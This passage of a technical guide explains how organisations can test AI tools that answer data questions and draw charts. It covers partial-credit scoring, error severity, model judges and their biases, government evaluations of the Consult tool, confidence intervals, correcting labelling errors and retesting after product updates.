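| Data | Rows, fields and calculation |
| Chart type | Whether the chart suits the data, such as a line for a trend |
| Function | Axes, filters and sorting |
| Design | Colours, labels and interactive details |
| Text | Factual accuracy, stated assumptions and insight |
| Conversation | Consistency and use of earlier requests |

These criteria are sensible, but they come from people who work with data. Non-specialists may care less about a chart's interactive details than about whether they understand the words on it. A team can find out by showing its own users a few answers and asking what is wrong with each one.

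Most of the scores allow partial credit. For data fidelity, which covers the rows and the calculation, the rule is:

```
100  if the data matches the reference answer
 70  if the rows and fields match but the calculation differs slightly
  0  otherwise
```

If the reference answer sums the Quantity column but the tool counts its entries, the tool's answer scores 70. If the chart uses only 80 of the 100 rows, it scores 0.

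For filters, Lexara compares the conditions in the two answers:

```
filter score = 100 × matching filters / all distinct filters in the two answers
```

Suppose the reference answer covers 2023, and the tool's answer covers only the West region in 2023. Lexara gives it 50 points because one of the two filters matches, and adds 10 if the matching fields hold the same type of data. Filtering on February instead of January scores 0. Using a column called SalesRegion instead of Region scores 100 if both filters select the West.

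### Should an error that reverses a decision score 70?

In the paper's own example of the 70-point error, the sum and the count are both 200. That can happen if every order is for one unit, and then the mistake does no harm. It's different when order sizes vary. The invented figures below split the sales table from the first section by region, with money in thousands of pounds:

| Region | Orders, Year 2 | Units, Year 2 | Net revenue, Years 1 and 2 | Profit, Years 1 and 2 |
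| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| East | 300 | 600 | 60, 70 | 25, 20 |
| West | 200 | 1,000 | 40, 50 | 15, 5 |
| Total | 500 | 1,600 | 100, 120 | 40, 25 |

A manager asks which region sold more units in Year 2 to decide where to send stock. The right answer is the West. A tool that counts entries instead of adding up quantities will answer the East, and the manager will send the stock to the wrong warehouse. Lexara's rule would score this answer 70. A tool that added up the quantities but left out five small orders would score 0, despite naming the right region.

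The users disagreed about how serious such errors are. One said of a count in place of a sum, "It's not a big deal". Another said that a chart labelled profit that clearly counted rows was "a fail for me". A score of 70 fits the first user's view.

Other scores have the same problem. Profit for Year 2 is 25. If the tool wrongly added a filter for the West, it would report 5, but the filter score would still be 60. Lexara gives 87 for field similarity if the tool uses the shipping date instead of the order date, even though that mistake could move December's orders into the next year. One developer who tried the toolkit noticed that even empty charts got high scores.

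There is a good reason for partial credit, though. Palani and Setlur designed the scores to help developers find and fix faults, and a 70 tells a developer that the tool found the right data and has one setting wrong. A plain "wrong" would be less useful. But a team deciding whether staff can rely on the tool needs to know how much harm an error would do, so it should record the severity separately:

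| Severity | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| None | The answer is correct or an accepted alternative |
| Minor | The figures are right but the presentation is poor, or the tool visibly fails |
| Moderate | A figure is wrong, but the decision would be the same |
| Serious | The answer looks plausible and could change the decision |

To decide whether an error is moderate or serious, the team can show the tool's answer to the person who makes the decision and ask what they would do. The team should then count the errors at each level instead of averaging the scores. Nine answers with 100 points and one with 70 average 97, which sounds excellent even if the answer with 70 leads someone to send stock to the wrong warehouse.

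### Two weeks with six developers

Palani and Setlur tried Lexara with two engineers, a designer and three product managers, all from the group of 22 developers they had interviewed earlier. After a 30-minute introduction, the six used it for two weeks on their own data and prompts, kept a daily log and gave a final interview. They ran 38 experiments with ten models and six sets of instructions, and wrote 57 test cases of their own.

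They liked seeing the tool's chart beside the reference chart, and seeing why a score was low. One switched from GPT-4o mini to Claude Opus 4 after Lexara showed that the smaller model was assigning fields to the wrong parts of the chart. Another disagreed with Lexara's recommendation of a small model because a different model scored higher in their own tally. The product managers and designers had trouble writing test cases, which had to be in YAML, a structured text format, and that is a good reason to start with a spreadsheet.

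The study shows that six people with experience of testing models could use Lexara and found it helpful. The paper's summary overstates this when it says that their feedback "demonstrated Lexara's effectiveness" in guiding the choice of model and prompt. The participants worked at a large technology company, the toolkit's makers ran the study, and nobody used another method for comparison. The study also didn't measure whether the models they chose gave users more correct answers. Tableau's *Which Model Speaks Your Data Language?* (2026) reports that the switch to another model brought "measurably better results", but the measurements came from Lexara.

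A separate check compared Lexara's scores with human ones on 120 answers. The rankings were similar, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.79 for data, fields and chart type (1 would mean the same order). The two raters had taken part in the two-week study, and Palani and Setlur had trained them to use Lexara's scoring rules. The result is good evidence that the software applies its rules much as trained people do. It can't show whether 70 is the right score for an answer that uses a count instead of a sum, because the raters followed the same rules.

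### Letting a model mark the answers

People can mark a small test by hand, but automation becomes useful when a team retests often or compares several models. The team behind GOV.UK Chat, the British government's AI assistant, tests it with both subject experts and automated tools. According to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026), the assistant's accuracy has risen from 76% to 90%.

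A model judge is a language model that scores another model's outputs. It receives the question, the tool's answer, marking instructions and usually a reference answer, and returns a verdict, often with a reason. It can treat "£1.2m" and "1,200,000" as the same amount, which a program that looks for an exact match would not. *Benchmarking Text-to-Python against Text-to-SQL* (2026) used a judge because exact matching can mark a correct result wrong when its columns are in a different order. Three experts then checked 600 cases and found the judge's verdicts consistent with their own.

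Judges can use different scales. Lexara's judges rate qualities such as coherence from 1 to 5, guided by examples that users had rated. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* describes a judge with four verdicts, from "Correct" to "Incorrect". The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) found that yes-or-no verdicts worked best for its judge. Yes-or-no questions, such as "Does this answer subtract cost from revenue?", are also the easiest for a person to check.

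Judges have known biases. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists typical sizes and remedies:

| Bias | Typical size | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Favouring the answer in a particular position | 5–15% | Randomise the order |
| Favouring longer answers | 10–20% | Adjust for length |
| Favouring models from the judge's own family | 10–25% | Use a judge from another family |

These biases vary between models. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most judges preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) also reports biases in judges that look at images, which matters if the judge sees the finished chart. Lexara avoids most position bias by scoring each answer separately against a reference, and it recommends using a judge from a different model family than the models being tested.

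Giving the judge more information can make its grading worse. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) reports that judges given the rows a query returned began to apply standards that weren't in their instructions, and that leaving the rows out solved the problem. One of the judges also flagged every faulty reference answer that the team had identified in BIRD's financial questions, so when a judge rejects an answer that looks right, the reference answer is worth rechecking too.

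To check a judge, people mark a sample of the same answers and compare their marks with the judge's. *AgentNLQ* (2026) did this for 235 database questions. The judge passed all 157 answers that people considered right and 4 of the 78 they considered wrong. This result is impressive, but the people were reviewing the judge's verdicts instead of marking the answers independently, so they may have been inclined to agree. The judge also saw only the first 500 characters of each table and could have missed errors further down.

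The two error rates matter because they distort the score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers a judge that passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If a tool is right half the time, this judge will pass 60% of its answers (45% that are right and 15% that are wrong). If a tool is right 95% of the time, the judge will pass only 87%. The judge makes the weak tool look better than it is and the strong tool look worse. A team that knows both rates can undo this:

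```
accuracy = (pass rate − share of wrong answers passed)
           / (share of right answers passed − share of wrong answers passed)
```

For the weak tool, this gives (60 − 30) / (90 − 30), or 50%. The second rate is hard to measure because it requires enough wrong answers, and 50 answers from a tool that is right 90% of the time include only about five wrong ones. Wrong answers from another model are an imperfect substitute, because a judge may be stricter with one model than with another. For the same reason, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against using one set of error rates for every model in a comparison without justifying it.

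### How the UK government tested Consult

Few organisations publish tests of the tools they use. The British government has published tests of Consult, which sorts the public's written responses to policy consultations into themes. Its users are officials who know the policy area and don't need to program. The government runs about 600 consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses. Consult suggests a list of themes, officials revise it, and a language model then assigns themes to each response.

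In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) report the first test of Consult on a live consultation, about regulating cosmetic procedures in Scotland. Six experts divided up the responses, then checked and corrected the themes Consult had assigned. The Incubator for AI, the government team that built Consult, describes a later, larger test in its *Consult Evaluation* (2025). That test used a consultation about disability benefits and involved 125 reviewers and 87,738 responses. Two people independently reviewed each of 17,000 responses to show how much people disagree with each other.

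| Test | Comparison | Identical themes | F1 score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cosmetic procedures | Consult and one reviewer | 60% | 76% |
| Disability benefits | Consult and one reviewer | 73% | 82% |
| Disability benefits | Two reviewers | 65% | 71% |

Much of this design is worth copying. The second test used real responses and took place before the department decided whether to rely on Consult. After the consultation closed, reviewers checked another 200 responses per question, in case later responses differed, and the F1 score was 85%. The team also found that Consult was about equally accurate for people with and without a disability.

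The claim that Consult agrees with people more than people agree with each other is less convincing, because all the reviewers started from Consult's labels and edited them. Suppose two reviewers each change a random fifth of the responses. Each will agree with Consult on 80% of them, but only about 64% will be left unchanged by both reviewers, so they will probably agree with each other less often than with Consult. Consult's advantage shrinks if reviewers tend to make the same corrections. The two comparisons also come from different phases, and officials gave more feedback on the themes in between.

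An annex covers responses that people sent through a campaign website, and here both comparisons come from the same phase. Consult's F1 scores with the two reviewers were about 46% and 42%, and the reviewers' score with each other was about 48%. In the next phase, Consult's score rose to about 86%. A change that large probably reflects the themes and the reviewing at least as much as the tool.

The Department for Transport, working with the Alan Turing Institute, tested a similar tool in two ways. The tool's F1 score was 75% when people labelled responses without seeing its labels, and 93% when they corrected its labels. The two tests used different questions, and the department had improved the tool for some of them, so not all of the 18-point gap comes from people's tendency to accept what they are shown. The gap is still a good reason to write reference answers before looking at the tool's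 output.

The choice of people to compare the tool with also matters. Paid online workers often disagreed about the themes, with kappas between 0.34 and 0.54, and the transport tool agreed with them slightly better than they agreed with each other. On one question that the department's own researchers labelled, their kappa was 0.77 and the tool's was 0.60. That comparison covers only 50 responses, but it suggests that a tool can do as well as paid online workers and still fall short of researchers.

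Both government teams checked the overall findings as well as single labels, and a sales team should too. Makinson and colleagues found that corrections usually moved a theme by about one place or less in the ranking. In their example question, the top three themes stayed the same but their order changed. Consult counted 318 responses for the first theme and 277 for the second, while the reviewers counted 250 and 329. The difference is harmless to a minister who only wants to know the main concerns, but it would be a serious error in a press release that named the most common one.

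The Scottish test also let reviewers label a response "Other" if its point was missing from the list of themes. They did so 793 times, and Consult did so 47 times. The reviewers later felt that most of these points had been on Consult's original, longer list, so the officials' edits may have caused many of the gaps.

A published test can also conclude that a tool needs supervision. The team's *Insights* page summarises a May 2026 evaluation of Extract, which turns planning documents into digital records. The evaluation found that Extract could cut the time needed by about half, but that it was "not suitable to be an automated solution" and that users had to review its output.

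### A test set for a sales-data tool

The eight test questions below use the invented regional figures from above. A real test set would need more, but these cover most of the types described in this section.

| Question as typed | Reference answer | Also accept | Serious error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Show me profit over time | 40, then 25 | Asking which profit the user means | A rising line |
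| profit yr 2 west | 5 | "£5,000" | 25, the total for both regions |
| which region sold most units in year 2 | West, with 1,000 | "West" without the figure | East |
| now the same for profit (follow-up) | East 20, West 5 | A chart with these values | West ahead of East |
| How are we doing in the East? | Revenue up from 60 to 70, profit down from 25 to 20 | Either measure, if named | "Growing", with no measure named |
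| avg profit per order year 2 | £50 | "About £50" | A figure that would change a pricing decision |
| profit by salesperson | The data has no salespeople | Offering profit by region instead | Invented names or figures |
| why did west sales drop in year 2 | They rose from 40 to 50 | Adding that profit fell | Reasons for a drop in sales |

The team asks each question except the follow-up in a new conversation, then repeats the whole set. Lexara runs everything three times by default. For each answer, the team saves the chart, the text, the query if the tool shows it, and the model version if known.

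Suppose the tool answers "East" to the question about units because it counted orders. That error is serious even if the answer might earn partial credit. Suppose also that, on the follow-up about profit, the tool leaves out the restriction to Year 2 and adds both years together, giving 45 for the East and 20 for the West. Both figures are wrong, but the East is still ahead, so the error is moderate if the manager only wants to know which region is more profitable, and serious if the manager is going to copy the figures into a budget.

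The tool gives £46 as the average profit per order. It calculated the average for each region (about £67 and £25) and took the midpoint, even though the East had more orders. An error of £4 might not matter to someone who wants a rough idea, but it would matter to someone planning a £48 discount on every order.

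## How to read the test results, set limits and retest

Suppose the sales team expands its test to 50 questions and the tool gets 45 (90%) right. Another 50 questions of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score, so the tool's accuracy on all such questions may not be 90%. The team has to allow for this when deciding what staff may use the tool for.

### What 45 out of 50 supports

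The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range from a method that captures the true value in about 95% of samples. For a share of right answers, the Wilson interval is a good choice:

```
centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)
margin = z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) / (1 + z²/n)
```

Here p is the share of right answers, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 45 out of 50, the centre is 87.1% and the margin is 8.5 points, so the interval runs from about 79% to 96%. The tool might get anywhere from about one answer in 25 to one in five wrong.

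| Right answers | 95% Wilson interval |
| --- | --- |
| 5 of 5 | 57% to 100% |
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% |
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% |
| 180 of 200 | 85% to 93% |

Many people use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which works for large tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small tests and found that the formula's intervals were too narrow. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a tool gets all 50 questions right, the formula wrongly gives a range from 100% to 100%.

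For a test with no failures, the rule of three gives a quick upper limit:

```
highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / n
```

If a tool fails at a rate f, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/n. A tool that answers 50 test questions without a failure may therefore still fail about 6% of the time. It takes about 300 clean results in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%.

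Toolmakers suggest much smaller tests. Databricks advises customers to aim for 10 to 20 representative questions, and Microsoft advises at least five in its guide to the same product. A test of that size can expose a missing definition of profit, but it can't show that a tool is right 95% of the time.

### Whether the questions resemble real ones

Both formulas require the test questions to be a random sample of what people will ask. Suppose a tool gets 95% of questions about totals right and 60% of questions about profit. If profit makes up a fifth of the test questions but half of the real ones, the tool will score about 88% on the test but be about 78% accurate in use. The team can correct for this by weighting the accuracy on each type of question by that type's share of the real questions, if it knows those shares.

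The formulas also assume that failing one question doesn't make failing another more likely. Databricks' *Test and monitor a Genie Agent* recommends including two to four wordings of most questions. That is a good way to find out whether wording matters, but the results for different wordings of the same question aren't independent. If a team tests 20 questions in three wordings each and the tool gets 54 of the 60 right, the formulas give an interval of 80% to 95%. But if the wordings of each question always pass or fail together, the test has only 20 independent results, and the interval is 70% to 97%.

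### Comparing versions

When a team tests two versions of a tool on the same questions, the questions that only one version answers correctly matter most. Suppose version A scores 45 out of 50 and version B scores 41. A was right and B wrong on seven questions, and the reverse happened on three. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time, so the team has little reason to prefer A.

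When a developer tests many versions of a tool and picks the best, its score is likely to overstate its accuracy. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives the example of a developer choosing among eight models and five prompts with 30 test questions. If all 40 combinations were right 80% of the time and their errors were unrelated, there would be an 84% chance that at least one got 28 or more questions right. The developer would then report an accuracy of at least 93% for a tool that gets one answer in five wrong. The developer can correct for this by retesting the winner on new questions.

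Arawjo's free program, evalstats, takes a spreadsheet of results, chooses suitable methods and marks which versions are statistically tied. It gives no statistics for fewer than 15 questions.

### Running the same question several times

If a tool has a 90% chance of getting a question right each time, the chance that it is right in all five independent runs is 0.9⁵, or 59%. But an average of 90% can describe very different tools:

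| Tool | Average accuracy | Questions right in all five runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right 90% of the time on every question | 90% | 59% |
| Always right on 45 questions, always wrong on 5 | 90% | 90% |

With the tool in the top row, a user who asks again will often get a different answer and notice that something is wrong. The other tool repeats its mistakes, so asking again doesn't help, but the team can find the five questions it gets wrong and fix the mistakes or warn users about them. Earlier results suggest that most tools fall somewhere in between, and the repeatability study of exploratory-analysis agents found that taking consistency into account can change which model is best.

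The team should therefore run each question three to five times and report both the average accuracy and the share of questions answered correctly every time. Five runs of 50 questions don't count as 250 questions in the Wilson formula, because the extra runs add no new questions.

Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst evaluations* similarly advises customers to run the same test several times to learn the normal range of scores before setting a pass mark, because the tool can produce different SQL each time.

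### When labelling errors distort a chart

Some tools label texts and chart the results, such as the share of customer messages that are complaints. Sensitivity is the share of real complaints that the tool finds, and specificity is the share of other messages that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose both are 90% and 10% of 10,000 messages are complaints. The tool finds 900 of the 1,000 complaints and wrongly flags 900 of the other 9,000 messages, so the chart shows 18%:

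```
reported share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)
         18%   =    0.9 × 10%             +        0.1 × 90%
```

More data doesn't fix this. A confidence interval for the reported share runs from about 17% to 19%, which looks precise but excludes the true share, 10%. The errors also make differences look smaller. If complaints double from 10% to 20%, the chart will show a rise from 18% to 26%.

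Rearranging the equation gives the true share:

```
true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
```

For the complaints, this is (0.18 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8, or 10%. The previous section applied the same correction to a model judge.

To estimate the two rates, people label a random sample by hand and compare their labels with the tool's. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for a model that classified 65,704 pairs from reviews of scientific papers as similar or not similar. On 164 hand-checked pairs, the model's sensitivity was 87% and its specificity was 97%.

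The correction depends heavily on these estimates. Suppose people label 200 of the messages and find 20 complaints, and the tool wrongly flags 18 of the other 180. The interval for its specificity is 85% to 94%. The corrected share of complaints would be 4% with the lower figure and 14% with the higher one.

It also assumes that the tool makes errors at the same rate everywhere. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a comparison of two models in which the judge was much better at marking one model's answers than the other's. Correcting both scores with the same error rates gave a confident result in the wrong direction. The same could happen if a company measures error rates on messages from the East and uses those rates to correct the figures for the West.

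### Combining hand labels with the tool's labels

A team that has labelled 200 random messages already has an estimate of the true share, so it should ask whether the tool's labels add anything. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a method (PPI for short) that combines the two. For a simple share, a later version called PPI++ works like this:

```
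estimate = share in the hand-labelled sample
           + λ × (tool's share in all texts − tool's share in the sample)
```

Suppose people find complaints in 11% of the sample. The tool flags 20% of the sample but only 18% of all messages, so the sample probably contains slightly too many complaints. With λ at 0.5, the estimate falls to 10%. Setting λ to 0 leaves out the tool's labels, and setting it to 1 gives the original PPI. PPI++ sets λ according to how well the tool's labels match the human ones.

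These are approximate 95% margins for the example with 10,000 messages and 200 hand labels:

| Method | Margin of error |
| --- | --- |
| Correction with sensitivity and specificity | ±5.3 points |
| Original PPI | ±4.3 points |
| Hand labels alone | ±4.2 points |
| PPI++ | ±3.3 points |

In this case, two of the three ways of using the tool's labels are no better than ignoring them. The third, PPI++, helps about as much as labelling another 120 messages by hand. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a model's labels are worth using if their squared correlation with human labels is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The squared correlation here is 0.39, even though the tool labels 90% of the messages correctly.

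Design-based supervised learning (DSL) is more flexible, because people can label some kinds of text more often than others. They might check one message in 10 from a small region and one in 50 from a large one. A statistical model then predicts the human label for every text from the tool's label and other facts, such as the region. For the texts that people labelled, DSL adds a correction:

```
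corrected label = prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of selection
```

Suppose the prediction for a message is 0.8, where 1 means a complaint, and a person decides that the message isn't a complaint. If the message had a 1 in 50 chance of being selected for checking, its corrected label is 0.8 − 0.8/0.02, or −39.2. That number makes no sense as a label for one message, but it also accounts for errors on similar messages that nobody checked. Averaged over enough messages, the corrected labels give an unbiased result.

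The size of that correction also shows why DSL needs many hand labels. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared DSL and PPI on four datasets and found both unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. DSL was more accurate than PPI on average, but on a misinformation dataset it did worse than expert labels alone at every sample size, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They were estimating how several factors affect an outcome, which is harder than estimating one share. Arawjo accepts as few as 15 labels, but only as a minimum for reporting any statistics.

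Both methods can also fail if someone picks interesting messages to label instead of sampling them, because nobody then knows each message's chance of selection and the correction may be wrong. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), which introduced DSL, also warns that DSL needs accurate human labels and a collection of texts that is complete from the start. New messages arriving every week would need new samples.

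*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) proposes that, when human labels are unreliable, an expert decide the correct labels for a random part of the sample. This part can include a larger share of the cases where two people disagreed, but it must also include some where they agreed. In the paper's experiments, this reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using only the expert's labels.

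A small team that wants one number for a report should usually label a few hundred random texts by hand and calculate the number from those labels alone. *Large Language Model Hacking* describes using only the human-labelled sample as the simplest approach. The corrections are more worthwhile when the tool is accurate and human labels are expensive.

### From results to limits

Whether 90% is good enough depends partly on what the organisation does now. The team can give some of the test questions to the people who normally answer them, with the usual time and data, and mark their answers by the same rules. If analysts get 96% right but take two days, the tool might still be better when someone needs an answer the same day. If managers guess, even a mediocre tool could be an improvement, unless its charts make them more confident in wrong figures.

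The cost of serious errors can matter more than average accuracy. Suppose each answer saves £10 of staff time and each serious error costs £2,000. The savings disappear if the tool makes one more serious error per 200 answers than the present method. To show that the tool makes fewer than one serious error per 200 answers, the team would need about 600 test answers with no serious errors. A small test can't show this, so for such decisions somebody should check every answer, however well the tool scored.

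For cheaper decisions, the team can set limits by type of question. The score of 45 out of 50 might break down like this:

| Type of question | Right | 95% interval | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly totals | 20 of 20 | 84% to 100% | Allow |
| Comparing regions | 14 of 15 | 70% to 99% | Allow, but check before moving stock |
| Profit | 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% | Block until someone adds a definition and retests |
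| Follow-up questions | 4 of 5 | 38% to 96% | Test more |

The team should decide the question types and pass marks before seeing the results. Otherwise, they can easily find some group of questions on which the tool happened to do well.

The tool then has to decline the kinds of questions it failed in testing. The simplest way is an instruction such as "For questions about profit, refer the user to the finance department", but a model may not always follow it. The team should test the instruction with questions the tool ought to decline, including ones that say "margin" or "how much did we make" instead of "profit", and with permitted questions it might wrongly refuse. Removing data is a stronger restriction. If the builder hides the cost column, the tool can't calculate profit, but it may chart net revenue instead.

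### Verified queries and built-in tests

People can prepare answers to common questions in advance. In Power BI, according to Microsoft's *Prepare your data for AI*, they can attach a chart to a list of trigger phrases. When a user's question matches a phrase closely enough in wording or meaning, Copilot shows that chart, with a checkmark and the matched phrase, instead of generating a new one. For example, the trigger phrase "snowboard sales by month" should match "What are the snowboard sales for October?" but not "Ski bib sales by month".

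The matching can go wrong, so a team should also test near misses, such as a request for "profit margin by month" when the chart shows profit. The checkmark covers the chart but not the text beside it, which is still an AI summary. The chart also keeps any filters its author applied, and users can't override them.

Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst Verified Query Repository* describes a looser approach. Someone stores a question with a SQL query that answers it, and the model uses the query as a guide for similar questions. In Snowflake's example, the data description defines profit as an amount minus a cost, which would settle the "profit" problem for that table. The model still writes the final query, so it can make mistakes. Snowflake warns that an incorrect stored query can make the tool less accurate.

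Current products also include ways to run tests:

| Product | How it tests answers | What to watch for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Snowflake Cortex Analyst | Compares results with those of verified queries, after hiding the queries under test from the model | No follow-up questions |
| Databricks Genie | Runs up to 500 questions and compares results with reference queries, or has a model judge mark them | Each question starts a new conversation |
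| Copilot in Power BI | The author tries questions by hand, then ticks "Approved for Copilot" | The label gives no score |

Hiding the queries under test prevents the model from copying the answers. But verified queries are questions that somebody has already answered, so they may be easier than what users ask. Snowflake can also suggest improvements based on the failures. A team that accepts them should set some questions aside for a final check.

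Databricks' marking rules are mostly sensible, but the team has to know them. The default test accepts numbers that agree to four significant digits and ignores the order of the rows. It marks results with extra columns as bad, and empty results too, although "no orders" is sometimes the right answer. One button has Genie write the reference query, and another replaces the reference answer with Genie's own. Both save time, but if the team uses them carelessly, the test could end up comparing Genie's answers with its own earlier mistakes.

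Microsoft's *Get your data ready for AI usage in Power BI* advises approving the data only after testing it. The approval tick is therefore useful evidence that someone was satisfied, but it doesn't show users how many questions that person tried.

Verified queries should work for the exact questions they cover, because a person has checked them. It is less clear how much they help with other questions. The makers' documentation says they improve accuracy but gives no figures, and there is little independent evidence. A team can measure the effect by taking the questions from half of its verified queries and testing the model on them twice, once with the other half of the queries available and once with none.

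### Updates and retesting

A test result applies to the version of the tool that the team tested, and that version may not last long. In April, Snowflake's *Improved SQL generation in Cortex Agents* (2026) announced that Cortex Agents now write SQL themselves instead of passing the job to Cortex Analyst. Snowflake reports better accuracy, and customers didn't have to change anything. In August, Snowflake (2026) recommended that all Cortex Analyst customers move to Cortex Agents. These changes may well be improvements, but a customer who tested the tool in March would have results for a different system.

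Some products change models automatically. Techzine reports that a Snowflake gateway can switch between models when their price or performance changes, without anyone rebuilding the application. Administrators choose which models it may use, so they can limit it to those the team has tested.

DA-bench's *Snowflake Cortex Analyst* page lists the product's scores on 22 dates between December 2024 and October 2025. They ranged from 48.8% to 69.7%, and fell from 67.8% to 52.0% within two weeks in September 2025. These changes in score are weak evidence that the product changed, because the test changed size and ordinary variation between runs could explain some of the difference. Unsupervised, the company behind DA-bench, sells a competing tool.

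The scoring can change as well. On 13 October 2026, Snowflake moved its default test to a newer model judge and warned that scores could shift. A team that saw its accuracy fall that week might have blamed the tool when only the scoring had changed. Snowflake's *Version targeting for Cortex Agent and Cortex Analyst evaluations (General availability)* (2026) describes settings that fix the version of the agent and of the scoring method. However, the tool can still change if only the judge's version is fixed, and a fixed judge stops working when the supplier retires its model.

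| What changed | What to retest |
| --- | --- |
| The model, or the software around it | The whole test, several times |
| An instruction, definition or verified query | The whole test, because fixing one answer can break others |
| A table or column | Questions that use it, and a sample of the rest |
| The users or the kinds of question they ask | New questions from those users |
| The judge or marking rules | Nothing new, but mark the saved answers again |

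Because suppliers don't always announce changes clearly, the team can also run 10 or 20 of its questions every week on the frozen data. These questions should use fixed dates, since the right answer to "sales last quarter" changes every quarter. If the tool starts to fail several questions it had always answered correctly, the team should run the full test. Snowflake's evaluation page lists such questions as "regressions".

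### Checking live answers

Even if the tool stays the same, people may start asking it different questions. Someone should therefore check a random sample of real questions, working out the answer to each before looking at the tool's answer. User complaints are also worth reading, but like ratings, they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

Databricks has a page where managers can see users' questions and filter them by date, user or rating. In private conversations, managers can see the questions but not the full answers. An organisation that plans to check answers should tell its staff and agree on which conversations reviewers may open.

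If 5% of answers are wrong, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one wrong answer, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. A team could check 15 answers a week and add up the results every four weeks. If the team found a 2% error rate in its tests and the rate hasn't changed, four or more errors in 60 would occur only about 3% of the time, so that would be a reasonable signal to investigate. A single serious error might be enough to suspend that type of question until someone finds the cause.

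The team can check risky questions more often than others if it then weights the results by how many answers each check represents. Suppose staff ask 200 questions in a week, 20 of them about profit. The team checks 10 of the 20 and finds two errors, then checks 10 of the other 180 and finds one. Each checked profit answer represents two answers, and each of the other checked answers represents 18. The estimate is 2 × 2 + 1 × 18, or 22 wrong answers in 200 (11%), while dividing three errors by 20 checks would give 15%. A single error accounts for 18 of the 22 estimated errors, so the team should check more of the ordinary questions before acting on the estimate.
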